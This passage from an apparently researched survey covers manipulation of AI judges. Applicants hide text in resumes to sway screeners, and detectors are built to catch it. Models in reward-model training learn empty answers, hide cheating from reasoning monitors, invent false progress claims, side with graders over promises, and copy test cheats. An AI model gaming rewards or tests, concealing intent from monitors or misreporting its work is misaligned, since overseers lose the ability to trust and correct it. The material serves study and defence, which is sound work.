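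Puerto and colleagues also found that the gain per page fell towards zero as more pages adopted the best methods. They too compared against a pool in which no page had changed, so their result has the same limitation. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a 2026 critical survey, recommends testing at several levels of adoption, from none to all, and measuring the effect on other participants separately.

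Players in a prisoner's dilemma may show restraint if they meet repeatedly, because a player who cheats in one round risks retaliation in later ones. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models rival sellers this way and looks for the conditions under which they cooperate. Sellers may compete for years, but job applicants rarely know who else has applied and may never face the same rivals again.

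An applicant who hides text in a resume is still usually the only one in the pool to do so. If 1% of applicants do it, roughly the rate Zhang and colleagues found in real resumes, and they act independently, a pool of ten has a 9% chance of containing exactly one of them and a 0.4% chance of containing more. Chatbot prose is much more common, so the effects of many applicants using it at once matter more.

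### Why employers valued a tailored letter

Galdin and Silbert (2025) study whether employers in a real market end up hiring worse people, which a ranking of ten invented resumes can't show. Their paper, *Making Talk Cheap*, uses a theory of signalling that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973.

Suppose a letter tailored to the job improves an applicant's chances by an amount worth $10 to her. Writing it takes a capable applicant $4 worth of effort, because she understands the work, and a weak applicant $15 worth, so only the capable one writes it. The employer can then infer ability from the letter, even if it contains nothing new to him. If a chatbot lowers the effort to 50 cents' worth for both, both send tailored letters, and the employer can no longer use them to tell the applicants apart.

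*Performance Manipulation* (2026) derives the same result formally. When AI makes signals equally easy for everyone to produce, everyone sends the same one, unless the employer changes the evaluation.

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024 on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs and attach a written proposal. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how well it addressed the particular job. Employers chose the workers themselves, so this is evidence about human judges.

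Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. The same worker wrote more tailored proposals when she spent longer on them, and workers with more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. These patterns held even though the average worker spent only about a minute and a half reading the post and replying.

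In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes proposals. By 2024 the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and proposals from the tool averaged 11.9. The value of one standard deviation of tailoring fell by about 40%, to about $15. Galdin and Silbert overstate this fall when they write in their abstract that employers had a high willingness to pay for tailoring before language models "but not after". Tailoring also stopped predicting a five-star result, although the later estimate comes from only 1,659 hires.

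Proposals' scores varied more than before, so employers could still distinguish a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer revealed much about the worker. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer to write had lower scores.

### What if proposals revealed nothing?

Galdin and Silbert then built a model to estimate what would happen if written proposals lost all their value as signals. Each worker in the model has an ability and a cost of doing the job. She chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal, and effort is easier for more able workers. Her tailoring score depends on her effort and on chance. Employers see the score, the price and public information such as her reputation, and they hire whoever seems the best value.

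The researchers fitted the model to the market before ChatGPT. They estimated how price and effort affected a worker's chances of being hired, then inferred the ability and cost that would make each worker's actual choices her best ones. On these estimates, employers would pay $52 more for a worker one standard deviation higher in ability. Public information explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so the proposals mattered a lot.

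Finally, they removed the proposals and simulated the market again, with workers competing on price alone. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. High-ability workers with high costs, who had needed a strong proposal to justify a high price, were the worst affected. Their hiring rate fell by 24%.

Wages fell by 5% and workers' total benefit fell by 4%. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. They would therefore have little financial reason to restore the old system, even though the market as a whole became less efficient.

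These figures come from a simulation, and the actual market changed less. Galdin and Silbert estimate that tailoring there kept more than half of its value to employers. The simulated employers also can't respond by setting a test or asking more questions. Galdin and Silbert didn't measure ability directly, but used a model to infer it from how workers behaved, assuming that the workers were signalling.

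Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, study how employers responded to the writing tool's arrival, using PHP programming and internet marketing jobs on the same website between January and September 2023. The link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Workers who wrote their own tailored letters lost part of the benefit because employers couldn't tell those letters from ones written with the tool. The link between replies and a worker's reputation score rose by 22%.

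Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages. This doesn't refute the simulation, because workers used the tool for only 17% of letters, the study ends five months after the tool's launch, and the number of hires can stay steady while who gets hired changes. But the study does show employers adapting, which the simulation mostly rules out.

Relying on reputation instead may not help much. If public information explains only 3% of the differences in ability, reputation is a poor substitute for the information proposals used to provide. It also favours established workers, since a newcomer has no record on the website.

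A language model judge might not adapt at all. Experienced employers on Freelancer.com reduced the weight they gave to tailored cover letters more than inexperienced ones did, perhaps because they knew the applicants better. A judge with a fixed prompt doesn't learn from the workers it selects. Pagan and colleagues found that such judges favour cover letters that resemble the job advertisement, so an employer who uses one may keep rewarding tailoring after it has stopped being informative about applicants.

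### When better writing helps the employer

Help with writing can also make applicants easier to judge. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, ran an experiment with 480,948 people who registered on an online job market in June and July 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, got software that pointed out errors in their profile and suggested clearer wording but didn't write the profile for them.

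Employers hired 8% more of the people who got this help, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 13%. The ratings show no sign that employers were disappointed: on a ten-point scale, they gave the assisted workers 8.84 on average and the others 8.835. If good writing had been a signal of ability, the software should have let weaker workers imitate stronger ones, which should have disappointed employers. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that better writing helped employers see abilities the workers already had.

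The ratings could miss a drop in quality among the extra hires, who make up only about 7% of all hires in the assisted group. If employers had rated those people a full point lower, the group's average would have dropped by about 0.07, which is within its margin of error of 0.1. Van Inwegen and colleagues are more confident, and estimate an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the extra hires were 0.2 standard deviations worse. The experiment also can't show how many of the new jobs came at the expense of other applicants, and neither can the studies of a single manipulator.

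The two findings are still compatible. Galdin and Silbert scored general qualities such as correct English separately from tailoring. Before language models, employers paid for tailoring but showed no significant willingness to pay for the general qualities. Software that corrects grammar therefore doesn't affect the signal employers relied on, but a chatbot that reads the advertisement and writes the reply does, because it produces the tailoring itself.

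Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) generalize this in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. In their model, AI makes screening less accurate if it helps non-experts sound like experts, and more accurate if it helps experts more. Their experiments in hiring and startup investing found both effects. Giving people ChatGPT made evaluators 4% to 9% less accurate overall but more accurate about people from non-English-speaking countries, plausibly because imperfect English had been hiding some of those people's expertise.

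Ruth Adeyemi, the payroll applicant, could use a chatbot in both ways. She could have it turn her clumsy description of running a payroll for 60 people into a clear one, and the employer would learn more about her. She could also give it the advertisement and have it write two confident paragraphs about pension rules she has never studied. The employer would then learn less, because a pensions expert's letter would look much the same.

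The chatbot may also improve parts of a letter that have little influence on recruiters. In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't bring more interview invitations. Most of the improvements were in standard passages of this kind. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly.

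Competition affects how people use language models. Galdin and Silbert suggest that when jobs are plentiful, workers could use the models to explain what work suits them, which would help everyone find a better match. On Freelancer.com, the average coding job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. With that many rivals, a worker has more reason to try to look like the best candidate for every job.

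### Who pays?

Employers harm qualified applicants when they respond to manipulation with stricter rules. In the threshold example, some qualified applicants had to inflate their scores to be accepted. An applicant who refuses to do so may lose the job to someone less qualified.

The burden is heavier for people who find manipulation difficult or expensive. Two 2019 studies, one by Hu and colleagues and one by Milli and colleagues, examined groups that differ in how difficult or expensive they find it. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) summarises these studies as showing that such differences can widen disparities even when the rule has to meet fairness constraints. It adds that people often copy applicants who have already succeeded. Someone who knows several successful applicants has more to copy, so differences in social connections make manipulation easier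 for some people than for others.

Unequal ability to manipulate also harms the employer, a problem that the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik analysed in 2019. They describe the information as muddled, because a high score can come from high quality or from skill at gaming. A simple version shows how quickly this happens. Let an applicant's score be her quality x plus a boost g from manipulation, and suppose the two are unrelated. When the employer estimates quality from the score, the best weight to put on differences in score is

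w = Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(g))

where Var, the variance, measures how much each quantity differs between applicants. If everyone gets the same boost, Var(g) is zero and w is 1. The scores are all inflated, but the employer can subtract the boost and has lost nothing. If the boosts vary as much as quality does, w falls to one half. If their standard deviation is three times that of quality, w is one tenth, and the employer should nearly ignore the score.

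Manipulation therefore harms the employer less when all applicants do it than when only some do. Ten applicants who all use the same trick may stay in their original order, but a single applicant who uses it can pass the other nine. Baxi and colleagues didn't test this in the unequal pool, where the two experience groups never manipulated together. When chatbots help the weakest writers most, as Cui and colleagues found, the boost depends on quality, so it cancels some of the real differences between applicants and makes the score even less useful than the formula implies.

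Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, extend the argument to every possible hiring rule, including rules that accept some applicants at random. In their model, an employer sees each applicant's credentials and work history, and reads a report that the applicant can inflate. Skill at inflating the report varies between people and is unrelated to the job. As this variation grows, the best rule for society, counting both good matches and applicants' wasted effort, approaches one that uses only credentials and work history.

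An employer who cares only about whom it hires has no reason to stop asking for reports that don't affect its choice, even if every applicant spends an evening on a letter. Qian and Yu give an example in which the reports no longer affect who gets hired, but applicants still spend almost as much effort on them as the job is worth to them. Abolishing the letter would save them that effort. It would not help a capable newcomer with few credentials and no work history, for whom a letter that employers could trust was one of the few ways to show ability.

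## Do AI models learn to write for the judge that scores them?

An AI model in training is also a subject. It writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training changes the model so that it writes more answers like the high-scoring ones. Developers call this *reinforcement learning*. If an empty or misleading kind of answer happens to score well, training makes it more common. This can happen without anyone telling the model what scores well, and without the model wanting a high score.

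Researchers have seen models learn to write for their judge in a few training runs. Much of the other evidence comes from experiments in which researchers wrote the misleading text themselves or taught the model something about its judge. Those experiments show how judges and models react, but not how often training alone produces this behaviour.

### Training against a reward model

In each round of training, the model writes several answers to each request in a set, and the judge scores them. Software then adjusts the model to make the high-scoring answers slightly more likely and the low-scoring ones slightly less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

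Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the judge's score. Training then aims to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the trained model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over those answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model more often gives answers it used to give rarely. The developer chooses β, which sets the weight of the penalty.

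A job applicant in strategic classification faces a problem of the same form, f(x′) − c(x, x′). The judge's score corresponds to the verdict, the starting model to the honest resume, and the divergence term to the manipulation cost. The model's best response is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales everything. The reason is that at the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer, and solving for π(y) gives the formula.

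### A worked example

Suppose a judge gives 0.6 to all of a model's honest attempts at a hard question. One time in a thousand, the model writes only an empty opener, a phrase that announces an answer without giving one, and the judge gives that a 1. Training multiplies the odds of the opener by exp(0.4/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Opener's share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
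| 0.1 | 55 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 75% |
| 0.03 | 617,000 | 99.8% |

At a β of 0.1 the gaming is a minor problem, but at 0.05 the model mostly doesn't answer. A developer who relaxes the penalty in small steps could therefore see little gaming for a while and then a great deal.

The penalty for an answer depends on how rare it was at the start, so a manipulative answer gets the same penalty as an equally rare correct one. Writing the opener every time would incur a penalty of β × log(1,000), or about 6.9β. That is 0.69 when β is 0.1, which is more than the 0.4 the model could gain, and 0.35 when β is 0.05, which is less.

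Answers with equal scores also keep their starting ratio, however weak the penalty. Suppose the same model initially writes a full, correct solution 1% of the time, and the judge also scores it 1. The solution stays ten times as common as the opener, and at a β of 0.05 it makes up 88% of the answers and the opener 9%. Gaming therefore does the most damage where honest work rarely gets the top score, either because the task is too hard for the model or because the judge scores good answers too low.

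Real training only approximates this optimum, because it can reinforce only the answers the model writes. But a run that samples a million answers to such questions will include about a thousand of these openers, which gives training many chances to reinforce them.

### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues studied how real quality changes as a model gets better at scoring well with a reward model. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its labels, then optimised answers against those models. The gold-standard score rose at first and later fell, and they called the harmful part of the process *overoptimisation*.

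*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their curve as

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where R is the gain in real quality, d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. If the formula holds that far, the entire gain has disappeared by the time the divergence is e², or about 7.4, times what it was at the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curve.

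The 2024 study found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length, an obvious thing for a model to exploit, didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Both studies measured real quality with a model's judgments, so they describe the general pattern better than the point at which a real product would start to get worse.

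### A model that stopped answering

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that one of their own training runs went much like the worked example. A model was learning to answer reasoning questions, and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Without anyone suggesting it, the model had learned to write only short openers with no reasoning after them, which the judge kept marking as correct.

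The researchers then chose ten content-free strings, including single punctuation marks and opening phrases in several languages, and submitted them as answers to various judges. The questions came from five collections, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. The table shows how often judges accepted a string as correct, on average and for the most successful combination of string and collection.

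| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with extra examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The worst case matters more than the average because training will settle on whatever works best. On one collection of competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, accepted the most effective opener 90.9% of the time. Few models of that size or smaller could have scored as high by trying to solve the problems.

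Even with the right answer in its prompt, a judge can accept a submission that contains no answer at all, perhaps because it works out the solution itself and then credits the subject with it. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero, which supports this explanation. But on a collection of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Having the judge reason first and take a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the overall rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

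Zhao and colleagues' main remedy was to retrain the judge. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary judging examples. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with human raters about as well as before.

The paper gives the extra examples too much credit. Training the same small model on the ordinary examples alone cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the extra examples reduced it by only one more percentage point. They lowered the worst case more, from 11.5% to 2.9%. The test also used a fixed list of strings, and when Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases with similar meanings, they found new ones that fooled GPT-4o. A new training run against the retrained judge would be a harder test, because the model being trained would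 keep searching for anything else the judge accepts.

### Reasoning written for a reader

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A judge that reads this reasoning may learn more about the work, but the subject then writes more of the judge's input.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The measurements are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. When the model cheated, it failed to mention it 11.2% of the time at the start of training and 36.4% of the time by the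 end.

If the signs of cheating in the solutions accurately reflect how much the model cheated, silent cheating roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). The model still mentioned most of its cheating at the end. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run and not part of any product, but the model learned to leave out the words that lowered its score without anyone teaching it to hide anything.

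Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a similar 2025 result by Baker and colleagues. Baker and colleagues had a monitor read the reasoning of coding agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, and included the monitor's verdict in the reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

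Reasoning can mislead a judge about success as well as about cheating. *Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) covers 800 records of agents carrying out tasks on websites, such as booking a hotel. Each record held screenshots, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. The researchers had a language model rewrite only the reasoning, so the agents had not learned to write it that way themselves. Nine judges then decided whether each agent had succeeded.

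False claims of progress had the largest effect, raising the share of failed tasks that GPT-4o judged successful by 27 percentage points, from about 29% to 56%. The 90% in the paper's abstract appears to be a relative increase. In one case, an agent clicked on the wrong check-in date, and the judge changed its verdict from failure to success after the agent's reasoning was rewritten to say it had selected the right one. A more confident tone with no new claims typically added 5 to 10 points. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, which interpret images better, were harder to mislead.

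The judges had screenshots that contradicted the agent's false claims, but they often accepted its account anyway. A warning not to trust the reasoning reduced the effect on GPT-4o from 27 points to 18. Hiding the reasoning prevents this manipulation, but it also made judges miss more real successes, by up to about 13 points for o4-mini.

*Gaming the Judge* shows that a developer who used these judges as reward models would reward such claims, but it doesn't show that agents learn to make them.

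### Do models learn to follow the grader?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model could adapt to each new grader, whereas a model that has learned only one trick will keep using it even when it stops working. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

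To separate them, the researchers gave models false beliefs. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The measure of reward-seeking for a feature f is

R(grader wants f, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants f, grader doesn't)

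where R is how often the model's code has the feature. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to set the two against each other, because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that everyone else shared it. Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models may recognise that as a test.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and leadership. The results changed comparatively little across versions when the grader was not involved and the conflict was between users, leadership and an invented European law.

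Another test measured honesty by giving the model a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect, and the model then mostly kept its promise, even though its documents said OpenAI's leadership took the opposite position.

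The researchers taught the model the beliefs but didn't teach it to act on them. Its tendency to act on them grew during OpenAI's ordinary capability training. The findings don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, and most of them concern coding tasks, where the grader is often a set of automatic tests rather than a language model.

Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of reward-seeking in models that had not been taught beliefs. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a grader would check and adapted their answers to it. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Some versions of o3 searched for the grading program and read it. On tasks designed to reveal such behaviour, two versions reasoned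 about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer publishes versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the finding about o3.

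*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. They could still be reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model also stops cheating once it predicts that the grader will detect it.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a habit that the judge never looks for. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread in a population. For the optimum in the worked example, write s = 1/β for the strength of training. The average level of any trait t then changes at the rate

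dE[t]/ds = Cov(t, r)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to score higher. The trait doesn't have to cause the score. If correct answers happen to be more confident, confidence spreads along with correctness, even under a judge that ignores tone. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in models during training.

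*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a related framework. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as working out what the grader rewards.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each kind of task has its own useful habit, and each of these habits starts out 10,000 times as common as the habit of working out what the grader wants. The training budget is enough to multiply the odds of a habit by e¹², or about 160,000, if every round rewards it. With only one kind of task, both habits get the full multiplier and the special habit stays 10,000 times as common. With ten kinds of task, each special habit gets a tenth of the rounds and a multiplier of e^1.2, or 3.3. The general habit still gets all of them, and it ends up almost five times as common as any special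 habit. (This assumes that both score equally well and that practice on one kind of task doesn't strengthen the special habits for the others.)

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. In the model, reward-seeking needs more varied training to become dominant if it is rarer at the start, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

This is awkward for developers, who usually add variety to training so that a model learns the intended goal instead of a shortcut that works in only one setting. Højmark and colleagues' results on o3 fit the prediction, but they compared earlier and later stages of one run and did not vary the mix of tasks. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on a narrow set of tasks and one on a broad set, with the same amount of compute, and compare the results.

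### Cheats that agents copy from each other

Models can also learn to game tests without further training. Vaid ran 17 experiments on programming problems that included a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. The agents were released models whose weights didn't change during the experiments, so anything they learned came from the text in their input.

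Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence about scoring in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The sentence didn't recommend cheating, but when single agents received it, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

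Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated as well. Vaid planted the original cheat in most experiments, so this figure measures how readily cheating spreads, not how often it starts. Models differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

One experiment replaced the automatic check with a language model that read the code. This judge approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, and that earlier cheat was nearly always labeled as rejected. Even a good judge may therefore face many attempts to cheat. In the same study, among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. But the difference nearly disappeared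 when a new agent took over with only written notes.

### How a trained model differs from a job applicant

Ruth Adeyemi, the payroll applicant, has to guess what the screener scores highly, because she can send an employer only one resume and will probably never see its score. Training adjusts a model using many thousands of scores from the same judge, so the model can learn what that judge scores highly without having to guess.

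Applicants and models also face different deterrents. An applicant who hides text risks her reputation, so the loss L in the comparison p > qL can be large. A model's only loss is a lower reward. If the developer penalises signs of cheating, the model can raise its score either by cheating less or by showing fewer signs, and in Google's run it showed fewer signs.

In other ways a developer is better off than an employer. The developer can read every answer, stop the training, repair the judge and restart from an earlier copy of the model, whereas an employer can't make applicants forget what they have learned about a screener. These advantages help only if the developer notices the problem. Zhao and colleagues could hardly miss a model that had stopped answering, but fluent reasoning that exaggerates an agent's progress would be much easier to overlook.

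Both kinds of subject can also be involved in the same text. When an applicant asks a chatbot for a cover letter, the model that writes it has usually been through many rounds of scoring. That scoring may partly explain why screeners built on language models rate such prose higher than human writing, although nobody has yet tested whether reward models cause this.

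## Can manipulation be detected?

Software can often find hidden text, because the text a program extracts differs from the page a person sees. Visible flattery and invented jobs create no such difference and are much harder to detect. Detectors also flag some honest subjects, and when few subjects manipulate, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

### Two detectors for resumes

To count hidden text in resumes, Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, and hireEZ now runs both in its own systems. The Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD) begins with four simple rules. It marks a piece of text in a PDF as suspicious if any of these is true:

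- The font is smaller than about 4 points.
- The text has almost the same colour as the background.
- The brightness of that part of the page hardly varies from pixel to pixel (a standard deviation below 3).
- Less than 1.5% of the pixels there differ from the background, so the text leaves almost no ink.

For the colour rule, HCD treats each colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and computes the distance

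√(ΔR² + ΔG² + ΔB²)

between the text and the background. The limit is 15. Text with the colour (250, 250, 250) on a white page, which is (255, 255, 255), has a distance of 8.7, so HCD marks it. The medium grey that many people use for dates has a distance of about 220. The brightness and ink rules catch text that is invisible for other reasons, such as transparency.

Around 2% of resumes break at least one rule. A language model then reads the suspicious excerpts and decides whether each is an attempt to manipulate a screener or an accident of formatting. HCD flags the resume if the model finds at least one attempt. The model never reads the rest of the resume, which keeps the average check to 1.35 seconds and a hundredth of a cent.

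The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA) turns each page into an image and separately extracts all the text from the file. A model that can read images then looks for extracted text that is missing from the images and judges whether somebody hid it on purpose. Because VDA has no rules about fonts or colours, it can catch a hiding method that HCD has no rule for, but it takes 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents per resume. For the whole collection of almost 200,000 resumes, HCD cost about $20 and VDA would have cost $2,680. The difference hardly matters to an employer with 500 applicants, who would pay less than $7 for VDA.

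### How accurate are they?

Zhang and colleagues compared the detectors on resumes from hireEZ's matching product, using GPT-5 as the model in both. VDA failed on many files, mainly because long resumes exceeded its time limit, so the comparison covers 62,029 of the 83,277 resumes. Both detectors flagged the same 517 resumes, HCD alone flagged another 276, and VDA alone flagged another 85.

The researchers then checked samples by hand. They counted a flag as correct if the text was in the file, a reader could hardly see it, and it looked like a deliberate attempt to influence a screener. All 100 of the resumes they checked from the 517 met this standard. So did 60 of 100 that only HCD had flagged and 41 of the 85 that only VDA had flagged. HCD's precision is therefore

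(517 + 0.6 × 276) / 793 = 86.1%

and VDA's is (517 + 41) / 602 = 92.7%.

An employer can also combine the two detectors. The last column below gives the share of known cases found. The known cases are the roughly 724 manipulated resumes that at least one detector caught, so this share overstates recall by leaving out any that both missed.

| Flag a resume if | Flagged | Precision | Known cases found |
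|---|---|---|---|
| HCD flags it | 793 | 86.1% | 94% |
| VDA flags it | 602 | 92.7% | 77% |
| Both flag it | 517 | 100% | 71% |
| Either flags it | 878 | 82.4% | 100% |

An employer could review every resume that either detector flags, but should wait until both agree before accusing anyone.

HCD's false alarms mostly came from harmless design features in resumes, such as decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by file conversion software, and unusual headers or footers. VDA's false alarms often came from the model wrongly reporting that visible text was hidden, which tended to happen when it had to compare a long text with many images.

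### Detectors that read only the text

General prompt-injection detectors are already available, both paid and free. They process only the text, not its appearance on the page. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained hidden text. The counts of flagged resumes can be calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Detector | Resumes flagged | Manipulated ones found | Precision |
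|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 12 | 7 of 100 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 11 | 5 of 100 | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | about 9,700 | 87 of 100 | 0.9% |

DataSentinel had a recall of 87% because it flagged nearly every resume. Its precision was below 1%, the share of manipulated resumes in the pool, so picking resumes at random would have done slightly better.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that tells a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the model's output, something in the text has probably distracted it. The researchers trained this model to be unusually easy to distract, so that an injection would reliably make it omit the key. In their own tests, on short texts such as phone messages and single sentences, the detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of injections. Several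 pages of ordinary resume may distract the model even without an injection, which would cause a false alarm. DataSentinel also worked less well when the injected task was the same as the application's own task. This is a problem for a judge that screens resumes, because an applicant who injects text wants it to do its normal task of scoring the resume, but give a better score.

PromptArmor asks a language model whether the input contains an injection. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4.1 as the model, this method missed 0.13% of injections and falsely flagged 0.56% of clean inputs on a test for AI agents. PromptGuard is a small classifier that Meta trained on known attacks. In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation for a newer version, Meta recommends training the classifier further on data from the intended application. It also recommends splitting long texts, because the classifier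 reads only 512 tokens at a time.

Both detectors look for instructions, but over 90% of the flagged resumes in the larger count contain only hidden data. If the 100 manipulated resumes in the test were typical, about ten contained instructions, so the seven that PromptArmor flagged may be most of those it was designed to find. The test also can't show how much better HCD and VDA are, because Zhang and colleagues chose the 100 resumes from those that both of their own detectors had flagged.

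More training would not help a detector that reads only extracted text to identify hidden skills. Suppose Ruth Adeyemi finishes her pension course and adds "pension administration, payroll reconciliation" to her resume in black type, while another applicant adds the same words in white. Extracting the text removes the colour, which is the only difference between the two lines, so the detector has to flag both or neither.

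*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) combines the two approaches. It first searches the extracted text for phrases that resemble known instructions to a judge. It then makes an image of the small area around each phrase, reads the image with character recognition software, and compares the result with the extracted text. It treats words that appear only in the extracted text as hidden, so it does not flag a paper that openly discusses prompt injection and prints examples.

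Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers that ICML had accepted in 2025. It flagged three, all false alarms. In two of them the character recognition had failed on non-English letters, and the third had a passage in very small type. The false alarm rate was only 0.09%, but PhantomLint found none of the hidden instructions that ICML's organisers had reported in a handful of accepted papers. The authors may have deleted the text by then, or the tool may have missed it. It did find the hidden instructions in all 113 documents Murray had collected, though he had found many of them by searching for phrases much like the ones the tool looks for. Since its first step is a search for instructions, it would miss a hidden list of skills.

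### Why rare manipulation produces so many false alarms

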